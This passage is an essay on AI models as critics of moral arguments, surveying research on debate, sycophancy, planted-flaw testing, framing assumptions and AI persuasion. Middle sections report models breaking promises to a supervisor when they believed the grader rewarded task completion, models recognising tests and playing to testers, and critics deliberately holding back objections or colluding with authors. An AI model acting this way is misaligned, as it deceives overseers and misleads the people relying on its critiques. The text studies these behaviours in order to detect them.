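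Instructions also matter. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to concentrate on convincing their opponent, the models changed their verdicts less and reached agreement much less often. A developer can make a critic more stubborn, but it may then defend its bad objections as firmly as its good ones. The three models are old, and newer ones that reason before answering may behave differently. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers tested later, did not tend to follow the previous speaker.

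Speaking order also affects judges. When debaters in the experiment by Carro and colleagues took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. If whoever makes an argument always speaks last, objections to it will look weaker than they are.

### Learning to please

Developers often train models on people's approval. People choose which of two replies they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people choose replies that agree with them more often than those replies deserve, the reward model will learn to favour agreement.

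Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to affirm what the user believes even when it is false. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each reply y to

P_new(y) = P_old(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward, β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Sycophancy increases if the replies that go along with the user tend to have higher values of e^(βr).

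Suppose a critic accepts a false premise in 30% of its replies and objects in the rest, and each accepting reply earns one more unit of reward than each objection. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of acceptance by e, about 2.7, and raises the share of accepting replies from 30% to 54%. With β at 2, the share rises to 76%. If the critic had accepted the premise only 1% of the time, the share would rise to just 3% and 7%, respectively, because this kind of training has less effect when a model already gives the same answer almost every time. Models' answers are probably less consistent on moral premises than on arithmetic, so approval could influence them more.

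Choosing among finished replies has a similar effect. If the developer generates five replies and keeps the one with the highest score, the critic in this example will agree whenever at least one of the five replies agrees, which happens 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

Researchers disagree about how much approval training contributes to sycophancy in practice. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training. Models learn to imitate example answers before they learn from preferences. By the end of the imitation stage, these three already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training made them more sycophantic in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the replies people preferred were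 only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

These findings are compatible with the mathematics, which covers only the case where agreement earns more reward. They suggest that leaving out approval training is not enough to produce a frank critic, since the example answers may already have taught the model to agree. Whatever the cause, the fully trained models in Yang and colleagues' study gave up correct answers to mathematical and medical questions 43% to 68% of the time when a user pushed back.

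The same problem arises with moral questions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of 11 models. In 48% of cases, the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. A critic like that could tell one hospital manager that the lottery is fair and another that it is not.

Models can also be too kind when they review a stranger's work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviewers gave scientific papers higher ratings than human referees did. Among reviews of machine-learning papers, it found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 written by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by Qwen and 16 of 50 by GPT, compared with 44 of 192 by people. The instructions had not asked for a recommendation. Even if a serious objection follows the praise, a judge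 who skims may remember only the praise.

A critic might also try to please whatever scores its work, which may not be the person who reads it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model trying to get a high score behaves like one trying to do the job properly whenever doing the job properly earns a high score. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about its grader, the process that scores its outputs. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. A second copy learned the reverse.

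Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish a programming task. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from early in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training seems to have made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed would earn a high score.

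These were programming tasks, and the models lacked the safety training that released models go through. But the result gives developers a reason to care what a critic believes about its judge. A critic may pad its list of objections if it expects the judge to reward length, or go easy on the lottery if it expects the judge to like it. Developers could test for this with the same method, by giving two copies of a critic opposite beliefs about whether the judge likes the argument. If the objections differ much in strength, the critic is adjusting them to suit the judge.

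### When holding back pays

Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that AI models can underperform on purpose. A critic would have a reason to do so if it stood to gain from it.

Let p be the chance that the critic's best objection defeats the argument, and q the smaller chance that a feeble one does. Suppose that defeating the argument is worth R to the critic, and seeing people accept the argument is worth V. The best objection then has an expected value of pR + (1 − p)V, and the feeble one qR + (1 − q)V. The difference is

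(p − q)(R − V).

Since p is larger than q, the critic does better by raising its best objection if R is greater than V, and the weak one if V is greater than R.

In a zero-sum debate the critic gains nothing when the author wins, so V is 0. If the best objection has a 70% chance of succeeding and a weak one has 40%, a critic who holds back wins three fewer debates in every ten, on average. The author cannot make up for this by going easy on the critic in a later debate, because whatever one gains the other loses, so no exchange of favours can leave both better off. Giving both a bonus when the judge finds the discussion constructive would bring back the risk of collusion that worried Irving and colleagues.

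V becomes large when the critic and the author share a goal. Suppose a hospital chain has trained both models to favour policies that save it money, and a lottery is cheaper to run than a careful medical ranking. The critic then helps the chain by raising an objection that sounds serious but is easy to answer. The public would have been warier of the lottery if nobody had reviewed it, so a lenient critic can do more harm than no critic.

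A zero-sum payoff is only a partial remedy. It sets the critic's reward during training, but the critic may learn to value something else, or may behave differently when it believes it isn't being scored. It also rewards the objection most likely to win, which may not be the best one. If this judge finds the man with cancer more striking than the patients who never reached the waiting list, a critic trying to win will talk about him. The payoff can also produce the quibbling and reluctance to concede that Google DeepMind's researchers saw in their critic.

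### Planting flaws to test the critic

A tester can check a critic without knowing its motives by inserting flaws into arguments, say 30 of them, and counting how many the critic reports. A critic that misses a share m of such flaws, independently of one another, would catch all 30 with probability (1 − m)³⁰, which is 5% when m is about 0.095. If the critic catches all 30, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 10% of flaws like these. If it misses one, the upper bound rises to about 15%. To lower the bound to 1%, the critic would have to catch all of about 300 flaws.

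Testers also have to count false alarms, because a critic that objects to every sentence will catch every planted flaw. With computer programs, they can include correct versions and see whether the critic objects to them. This is harder with moral arguments, because it is hard to find one that everyone considers flawless.

Planted flaws can help show whether a critic is unable to find objections or unwilling to raise them. A tester could give fresh copies of a critic the same argument with 30 planted flaws, telling some copies that a stranger wrote it and others that the reader of the critique did. If the critic reports 27 flaws when told a stranger wrote the argument but only 18 when told the reader did, the difficulty of finding the flaws does not explain the difference.

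All of this assumes that planted flaws look to the critic like the flaws authors make on their own. Suppose the planted flaws resemble only 60% of natural ones, and the critic misses 5% of those and 60% of the rest, such as assumptions the testers never thought to plant. The critic would probably do well on the test, but it would miss 27% of natural flaws overall (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60%).

The critic may also recognise a planted flaw as a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed a conflict between a grader's wishes and a user's, treated it as a test, and chose what they thought the testers wanted. If a critic can tell which flaws are planted, it could report all 30 and ignore any number of natural ones. The 10% bound would then be no evidence of how well it works on real arguments.

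A flaw added by hand is often easy to spot because it does not fit the text around it. Suppose a tester changes one sentence in the case for the lottery to say that transplanted kidneys last forty years, but a later paragraph still discusses patients who need a second transplant after fifteen. The critic can catch the mistake by noticing the mismatch. An author model's own mistakes are usually consistent with the rest of its text. Testers could avoid the mismatch by giving the author model a flawed premise and having it write the whole argument from it.

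The testers would then need a premise that everyone agrees is flawed, and ethics has few of those apart from false statistics and invalid steps. Suppose they choose the premise that the number of years a patient would gain does not affect the strength of that patient's claim. Many doctors would call this a serious mistake, but a convinced defender of the lottery would see it as the reason to hold one. If the critic does not object to the premise, the testers cannot agree on whether it has missed anything. Carro and colleagues make a similar point about debates on moral questions, where even the debaters have no known right answer.

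Removing part of an argument to see whether a critic notices the gap does not solve the problem. Suppose a tester deletes the paragraph in which the author deals with the man who has cancer. One critic will object that the argument ignores him. A more charitable critic will see that the author could easily exclude patients who are about to die, and will go on to something more important. The charitable critic will get the lower score, even though it may be the better philosopher.

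Testers could keep only the flaws that several experts independently recognise. The experts who judged Drucker and Mahowald's counterexamples often disagreed, so many planted flaws would probably be dropped. If 20 of the 30 remained and the critic caught them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 14%. But that bound would apply only to flaws that experts agree on, which are probably the easiest to catch. Planting more such flaws would tighten the bound without measuring how often the critic misses flaws that experts disagree about.

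## Can AI critics notice assumptions that everyone in the exchange shares?

Testers can plant only the kinds of flaw they know about, so they will never plant an assumption they hold without realising it. Often this is a framing assumption, one built into the way a question is posed, so that neither side disputes it. For example, if someone asks how a hospital should allocate its kidneys, the defender of a lottery and the defender of a medical ranking will both argue as though the number of kidneys were fixed. A person who thinks the hospital should first recruit more donors disagrees with both.

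### How a shared assumption escapes criticism

Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. One of her examples was research on human evolution. Charles Darwin had credited the growth of human intelligence mostly to men, who needed their wits to hunt and defend their families. Many later anthropologists also assumed that male hunting had driven human evolution, so they took chipped stones from early human sites as evidence that men had made hunting tools. From the 1970s, other researchers proposed that women's gathering had mattered at least as much. On that assumption, the same stones could be tools that women used to dig up and prepare plants.

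Anthropologists could not tell from the stones which account was right. While nearly everyone accepted the first one, they could argue for years about a stone's age or what animal it had cut without asking who had held it.

Longino points out in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that vigorous criticism within a community can even entrench a shared assumption, because people may trust it more each time it survives. She therefore distinguishes a narrow sense of justification, in which a claim has survived criticism from every perspective inside the community, from a broad sense that also includes outside perspectives. Contact with other communities could help, but the ones that could expose the assumption may be too far away, may have lived centuries earlier, or may not exist yet.

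Exposing an assumption does not refute it. If the assumption fits the community's data, goals and other beliefs, Longino asks members only to admit that they could have assumed something else, and to be less confident. This is a sensible standard for moral arguments too, since a determined critic can question an assumption behind almost any of them.

### What both sides of the space debate accept

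An opponent of settling space soon would normally say that the settlements will fail or that they cost too much. The two sides would then argue about survival rates and budgets, and would go on agreeing about at least four things:

1. The value of a future is the sum of the value of the individual lives in it. Bob did question whether extra people add to the total, but even his two imaginary worlds differed only in how many people there were and how well each of them lived. Someone who values a language or a landscape for its own sake would want to know about those as well.
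2. "We" are a single agent that makes a sacrifice and enjoys the result. In practice a few governments or companies would decide, other people would pay, and most of the benefit would go to people who are not yet born.
3. Delay is a loss. That follows if every life that nobody gets to live is a missed benefit. If nobody is worse off for never existing, waiting may cost nothing and allow time to do the job better.
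4. The options are to settle space soon or to forgo it. People could also wait a century, send only machines, or first agree on who may claim what.

Someone who accepts the objection "Settlements on Mars would die out" can lower their estimate of the benefits and keep asking the same question, so the objection stays within this frame. "There is no 'we' to make this sacrifice" is an objection to the frame itself, because anyone who accepts it has to ask a different question, such as whether a government may impose hardship on people who never agreed to the project.

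Debaters have little reason to challenge the assumptions behind a question. The judge usually shares them, so a debater who challenges them must use limited words on an argument that may sound evasive, while the opponent simply answers the question. Debate is useful because it narrows the dispute, but each round only narrows it further, and none returns to the original question.

The philosopher Janice Moulton made a related criticism of her own profession in *A Paradigm of Philosophy: The Adversary Method* (1983). She argued that philosophers treat surviving the strongest possible opposition as the test of a good view, and that this affects which questions they ask. They write moral theories to answer egoists and theories of knowledge to answer sceptics, although few people are either. The method also works better for single claims, which a counterexample can refute, than for whole systems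 of ideas. Moulton objected to making argument with opponents the model for all philosophical work, though she did not want philosophers to stop doing it. A developer who relies only on debate would be adopting the model she objected to.

### How well human experts have noticed

Training in ethics does not seem to stop the presentation of a question from influencing people's moral judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and non-philosophers the same moral cases in different orders, and the order swayed both groups about equally.

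The two researchers then looked for conditions under which philosophers would do better. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) reports answers from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. One pair of trolley problem cases involved diverting the trolley (Switch) and pushing a man in front of it (Push). The two acts received the same moral rating from 24% of respondents who read Switch first and 45% of those who read Push first.

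Professors who specialised in ethics did no better, with figures of 26% and 56%, counting a version of Push that used a trapdoor. Telling people to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds before answering didn't help, and philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion did no better. Wording mattered even more than order. In a choice between two emergency plans, 79% of philosophers picked the riskier plan when the results were described as deaths, but only 32% did when the same results were described as lives saved.

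In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers went on to endorse the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means as worse than harming them as a side effect. The later study found no such effect on philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, by Horvath and Wiegmann, is also slightly more favorable to philosophers. It tested five kinds of framing, which swayed moral philosophers overall but perhaps less than lay people. One question mentioned either the five swimmers an action would save or the fisherman it would kill. This choice affected only the lay people, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

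Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave different philosophers the same moral cases in different orders and found that the order affected their judgments. If all the philosophers had read Push first, they could have argued at length without discovering this effect.

Learned people have also shared much more serious mistakes. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, and scholars were still using the argument nearly two thousand years later. At Valladolid in 1550 and 1551, Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used it before a panel of judges to defend Spain's conquests in the Americas. His opponent was Bartolomé de las Casas, a friar who had once held native labourers himself. Both men were learned and determined, but Las Casas argued largely that native Americans did not fit Aristotle's description. This objection stayed within Aristotle's framework and left open the possibility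 that other people were slaves by nature.

Some of the people who rejected slavery itself had much less standing. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest to fellow Quakers suggesting that enslaved people had as much right to fight for their freedom as their owners had to keep them enslaved. Quaker meetings passed the protest along to one another and then set it aside. In 1787 Ottobah Cugoano published *Thoughts and Sentiments*, a book on slavery, in London. Slave traders had kidnapped him as a boy in what is now Ghana and shipped him to Grenada. The main British campaign aimed to end the slave trade, but Cugoano demanded an end to slavery too and argued that enslaved people had a duty to escape if they could.

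Cugoano did not need unusual philosophical skill to doubt that some people are natural slaves, because others had treated him as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science* describes the same pattern in research, where shared biases go unchallenged if no one involved has experience that conflicts with them.

### Spotting what matters in a cluttered account

A critic must be able to tell which facts matter morally to question what an argument leaves out. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call this ability moral sensitivity in *Beyond Verdicts*. They surveyed 69 papers testing the ethical competence of language models and found that almost all used cases in which somebody had already picked out the relevant facts. Only one paper gave models a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether models could tell that they needed to know more.

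Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, measured how much difference the preparation makes. In their first experiment, six models and some members of the public responded to 12 dilemmas from published studies by listing the morally relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and identifying what other information would be useful. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human participants on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying the relevant features.

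For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words and left the important facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. The researchers gave each system a score β relative to the human answers, which implies that its answer beats the human one with probability

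1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

GPT-4o scored 0.33 on the prepared dilemmas, an expected win rate of about 58%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 on the cluttered cases, an expected win rate of only about 41%. Once models had a list of features, they gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did.

The drop was modest, and the comparison favoured the humans because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each case but only each model's first attempt. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on the cluttered cases. But members of the public also judged the answers, so a philosopher or a model would have gained little by mentioning something most people overlook. The experiment therefore tests whether models notice what other people notice, which is easier than noticing what everyone else misses.

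Irrelevant material can also change a model's verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before moral questions, some unpleasant, like one about a foul smell, and others pleasant, like one about a picnic. In clear-cut cases, the unpleasant stories made one small Llama model over 30% less likely on average to choose the action that followed a moral rule. The answers of GPT-4.1, a larger model, barely changed in several of the tests.

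Newer models seem harder to distract. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had eight models list the relevant features of 1,000 cases, first in a clean version and then with clutter such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. They used software to score how similar in meaning the two lists were. Each model's average score was between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about.

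The researchers call this kind of stability necessary but not sufficient, because a model that gave the same vague answer to every version of a case would score perfectly. So would a model that overlooked the same important consideration both times. GPT-5.4 also wrote the cases, using themes from Claude Opus 4.6, so they are unlikely to include a consideration that neither model would think of.

### Refusing the question

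A critic that can list every relevant fact may still answer a question it ought to reject. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined this with about 3,000 requests for personal advice. One person had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding and asked how to become more fearless. A human reply said that the fear was normal and useful, while GPT-4o offered strategies for overcoming it. Across eight models, 90% of replies accepted the person's framing of the problem, compared with 60% of human replies. GPT-4o classified the replies, after the researchers had checked a sample of its labels against human ones.

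Some models have since improved a great deal. BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev that Arena describes on its website, has 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. Models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 rejected 43%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91%, while the best OpenAI and Google models reached 48%. These scores call for some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three AI judges. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it made several families of models worse. Arena suggests that developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the models use the extra time to construct an answer. The differences between companies suggest that the right training can teach a model to push back.

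Models can also reject impossible problems that look sensible. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote a physically impossible version of each of 30 mechanics problems by changing a value or an assumption. Three recent models were not told that a problem might be faulty, but they declined to solve the impossible versions in 78 of 90 cases.

How a falsehood is introduced also affects whether a model corrects it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on false statements that it could recognise as false. Only the way the falsehood was introduced varied, while the question and the request to correct mistakes stayed the same. With 18 of 25 facts, the model let the falsehood pass when the text presupposed it but not when a leading question contained it. The reverse happened with only one. Results from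 one small model may not carry over to larger ones, but this is the pattern to worry about in ethics, where a claim like "We should settle space soon" presupposes that there is a "we" without asserting it.

None of these tests contains a question like the one about space. An impossible mechanics problem contradicts the laws of physics, and an expert can recognize a nonsense question about software. But the assumption that value is a sum over individuals contradicts nothing, and many thoughtful people accept it. A critic trained to reject incoherent questions might therefore find nothing wrong with the space argument.

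### Critics with different moral outlooks

One way to bring in other assumptions is to instruct each critic to argue from a different moral tradition. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) describes ADEPT, a system that does this with personas, or roles that a language model plays according to written instructions. In each of two debates, six personas discussed what a hospital should do when it has too few ventilators for its COVID patients, and then voted on four policies. A consequentialist, an intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist took part in both debates. A Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist joined them in the first, and a Kantian and a legal adviser in the second.

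In Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, both panels voted four to two for the same policy, which ranked patients by their chance of survival and broke ties with a weighted lottery. But the majorities differed, and three of the four personas that took part in both debates changed their votes. In the first debate, the nurse and the consequentialist wanted doctors to move ventilators from patients who were getting worse to patients with better prospects. Both gave this up in the second debate, where the legal adviser said it might be illegal. The virtue ethicist left the majority to join the Kantian, who thought doctors should not take a ventilator from one patient to benefit another.

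Changing the panel introduced legal risk as a consideration, which changed how other personas voted. But each panel ran only once, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

ADEPT's creator lists a more basic limitation, "Choice of personas drives everything". The creator's example is that some injustices may never come up if nobody includes an advocate for indigenous health. Whoever sets up the panel has to suspect that a perspective is missing before adding it. The creator suggests building tools that propose missing voices. These could help organisers who have forgotten someone, but a model's proposals would reflect the assumptions built into it about which voices exist.

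A persona could also vote only for one of the four policies, even if it thought the hospital should transfer patients elsewhere or borrow machines. The creator plans to let personas amend the proposals in a later step, which would solve part of this problem.

It is also unclear how faithfully a model can represent a moral tradition. In the essay experiments by Kim, Chang and colleagues, a model playing different people produced much less variety than different people did. Snoswell and colleagues found that only 13 of the 69 papers in their survey tested whether instructions could move a model towards a different moral outlook, and that nearly all the theories behind the tests were Western. A model asked to criticise an argument as a Buddhist might give a Western textbook's version of Buddhism, and the people running the test might not notice.

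### Asking for a different question

Developers can also have critics frame the question before they see any argument. One copy of a critic could receive background material about space settlement, including who would pay and who would decide, and write down the question it thinks people need to answer. If it asks who may commit other people to a century of sacrifice, the judge learns that the original argument treated "we" as a single agent. Developers need to choose the material carefully, because a briefing that contains only launch costs and population forecasts already suggests that the question is about total gains and losses.

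Another method copies what Schwitzgebel and Cushman did with philosophers. The developer gives separate copies of a critic different versions of the question, such as whether we ought to settle space soon and whether governments may tax people now for the sake of settlers who do not yet exist. If the verdict changes, part of it came from the wording. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robots, and found that even models with high accuracy on each wording could give different answers to the same facts, so testing one version is not enough. This check is easier with AI than with philosophers, because a fresh copy of a model has not seen the other version, while a philosopher who has read one version will remember it when reading the next. But the check reveals only the influence of wordings that somebody has thought to compare.

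The simplest method is to tell the critic that the question may be faulty and ask what is wrong with it. Yang and Wang later tried this with four models from one provider. Three rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. A moral critic given the same instruction would probably find a hidden assumption in every question, and would often be right, since every question has some. It would also have to say which assumption the conclusion depends on, and how the answer would change without it.

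An objection to a shared assumption also needs a different kind of verdict. If the judge can only declare a winner, a critic who points out that value may not be a sum over individuals will usually lose, because the critic has refuted nothing. Following Longino's standard, the judge could instead state the assumption as a condition of the conclusion. The conclusion would then be that people have strong reason to settle space soon if value is a sum over individuals and delay is a loss. Readers who reject either condition would know that the argument gives them much less reason to agree.

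### What a well-read critic could add

The best reason for optimism is that a language model is trained on text about more moral traditions than any person could study. Longino worried that the communities able to expose an assumption might be too distant to consult, but a model can draw on the writings of many of them within seconds. Asked for a Confucian response to the space argument, it could generate the objection that obligations may depend on particular relationships, so people owe their grandchildren something they do not owe strangers on Mars. Most participants in an ordinary debate would not have thought of this objection, which challenges adding up lives without regard to whose they are.

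The tests also suggest that models often fail to use knowledge they have. Minerva-7B missed falsehoods that a text presupposed, even though it could otherwise identify them. When prompted for variety, the models in the essay experiments produced many more of the arguments that people had made. A better prompt can sometimes fix this kind of failure, though it can't supply missing knowledge. Claude's rapid progress on nonsense questions suggests that training can help too.

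Wide reading has limits, however, because a model learns mostly from what people wrote down and others preserved. The Germantown protest was forgotten until 1844, so a model trained on everything in print in 1800 would have missed it. Its training data could have included Cugoano, but also far more books that treated slavery as normal, so it would probably have learned to treat his view as eccentric. Today's models also miss objections that nobody has recorded, such as those of patients who never reached a kidney waiting list, and developers would have to ask these people directly.

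## Who decides that an objection has been answered?

Asking patients who never reached the waiting list what they think of a kidney lottery achieves little if nobody has to act on their answers. The Quaker meetings that received the Germantown protest never refuted it. They could set it aside because they had no duty to reply.

In science, an objection can keep a paper out of a journal or end a line of research, but a critic model's objection has no such consequences. The author model can reply without changing its conclusion, and a hospital can adopt the lottery without reading the exchange. To meet Longino's demand for uptake, somebody has to make rules about what happens after the critic has finished.

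If nobody may use an argument until every objection has been answered, no argument will ever be approved, because a model can keep writing objections indefinitely. If an argument instead stands until somebody upholds an objection, a busy official can approve it by doing nothing. A more workable rule would require a named person or body to select the serious objections by a fixed date and publish a ruling on each.

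Carro and colleagues told their debating models to use "persuasive rhetoric" as well as logic, and forbade them to concede. Those rules make sense in a study of debate, but when neither side can concede, only a third party can decide whether an objection has succeeded.

### Three possible deciders

Another AI model would be the cheapest judge and the only one that could keep up with the author, but it may find a reply satisfactory for the same reasons the author did. AI judges can also be too generous. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites CounselBench, a test based on 2,000 expert evaluations, in which AI judges consistently overrated models' responses and overlooked safety problems.

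A panel of lay people would bring more varied experience, and its members might have to live with the policy. Hearing both sides made the human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment somewhat more accurate. But lay people may not notice when a reply changes the subject, and a skilled advocate can win them over.

Experts are more likely to notice that an author has narrowed a principle without saying so. But they are few and slow, and the order in which they read two cases can affect their judgment. People who reject a philosopher's premises also have no obvious reason to accept the philosopher's ruling.

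Different objections need different judges. A proof checker can establish whether a step is valid once people agree on how to formalise it, and kidney specialists can judge whether a survival rate is accurate. A mixed panel that publishes its votes should decide whether the man with cancer is a good counterexample. If a patient complains that the lottery ignores people who could not afford the tests, the patient should at least have a say in whether the reply answers the complaint.

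### Persuasive answers and sound answers

Anyone who decides whether an objection has been answered will have to read replies written by very persuasive AI models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The persuaders were AI models and people, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win cash prizes.

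The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, but these debaters still finished 4.1 points behind it.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

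Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Listeners were also poor at detecting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

These results mean that a panel's satisfaction with a reply is weak evidence that the reply is sound, although the listeners heard only one side and a panel would also hear from a critic. The results don't show that the AI argued badly, and some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

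Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A panel could therefore vote once after the hearing and again some months later, and treat a large swing back as a warning. The swing wouldn't prove that the arguments were bad, because people forget good arguments too.

Formal debate produced a closer contest. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity and confidence, but only equalled them on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. The raters' own opinions also tended to move towards whichever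 side they thought had won, so a panel that finds a reply well argued may also come to believe its conclusion.

A model that argues well may still judge arguments poorly. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2026) found that models could sway both their opponents and the audience in informal debates with people. But the models could not show that they understood how good the arguments in those debates were, or whether a claim had premises to support it.

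People who knew or suspected that an AI was involved examined its arguments more critically, which is a reason to tell panels who wrote what. That may not be enough, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Limiting the length of replies looks more promising, as long as the limit leaves room for subtle points.

### What people can check without following the argument

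Some disputes will be too technical for a lay panel, or for the public reading its verdict. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) how a layperson should decide which of two rival experts to believe. People can look at credentials, track records, whether other experts disagree, and who stands to gain. AI critics can supply some of this evidence.

A score on a test such as the Conceptual Reasoning Index is the closest thing a model has to a credential. But it mostly shows that the model rates arguments the way a small group of researchers would, and few members of the public know who those researchers are.

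A track record is more useful, and a critic could build one quickly by looking for planted errors and false statistics. For counterexamples, the record could show only how often deciders had accepted the critic's objections. The record would also have to restart whenever the developer replaced the model, because a new version may behave differently under the same name.

Visible disagreement between AI critics is hard to interpret because a developer can easily instruct one model to disagree with another, whereas human experts who disagree in public usually each risk some of their reputation. Agreement also means little if the critics tend to make the same mistakes. A reader needs to know whether each critic was free to agree and which company trained it.

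A model has no salary or career to protect, but its owner has commercial interests. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could influence public disputes by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A useful disclosure would therefore name the owner and whoever paid for the review, and include the instructions the model received. Even then, outsiders could not easily check what the model had learned in training.

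### Being told and understanding

Suppose these checks work, and a trustworthy panel correctly announces that the lottery is fair and that its defender has answered every serious objection. The philosopher Alison Hills thinks a hospital manager who believes the panel may still lack something important.

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes moral understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why the lottery is fair can follow an explanation of why it is fair and give one in their own words. They can also work out the conclusion from the reasons, and the reasons from the conclusion, both in this case and in a similar one. The manager who has only heard the verdict may not know whether the hospital should hold a lottery for ventilators too. Hills compares these abilities to practical skills, which people acquire by practice and usually can't get from being told.

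She also thinks the manager's action would be right but lack moral worth, because the manager would be acting on the panel's word and not on the reasons that make a lottery fair. Still, she accepts that someone with poor moral judgment may do better to find a reliable adviser and defer to them.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that people rely on moral testimony all the time and call it taking advice. In one example, a couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding, because the couple's own interests might bias them. Sliwa compares this to a doctor who asks a colleague to read an X-ray when the patient is the doctor's friend. A manager whose budget would benefit from a lottery has the same reason to listen to outsiders.

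This is a good answer to anyone who thinks moral deference is always wrong. But the couple know their friend's judgment well, and nobody has had time to get to know a new AI model's judgment that well. Sliwa's examples also leave open whether the couple come to understand why the request is fair.

*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when the listener's existing beliefs contribute significantly to it. If the panel explains how the defender dealt with the man with cancer, the manager can connect the explanation to their existing beliefs about dying patients. A published ruling should therefore include reasons that readers can test.

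In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) make a related distinction between deferring to a source and taking inspiration from it. They imagine a biologist whose colleague always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake that her colleague knew nothing about.

An AI critic's objection can work in the same way, by prompting the manager to notice the patients who never joined the waiting list. But a bare announcement that an objection has been answered is useful only if the reader should trust whoever made it. A critic therefore needs much less authority than a decider, so society can use AI for criticism well before it has reason to accept AI rulings.

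### Asking the people affected

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that moral justification requires actual discourse with the people affected, not just published reasons. As Henselmans and colleagues explain, he distinguished justification that someone works out alone, addressed to nobody in particular, from justification addressed to the people affected, who can contest it. On this view, the lottery's defenders have to discuss it with patients, including those who never got onto the list.

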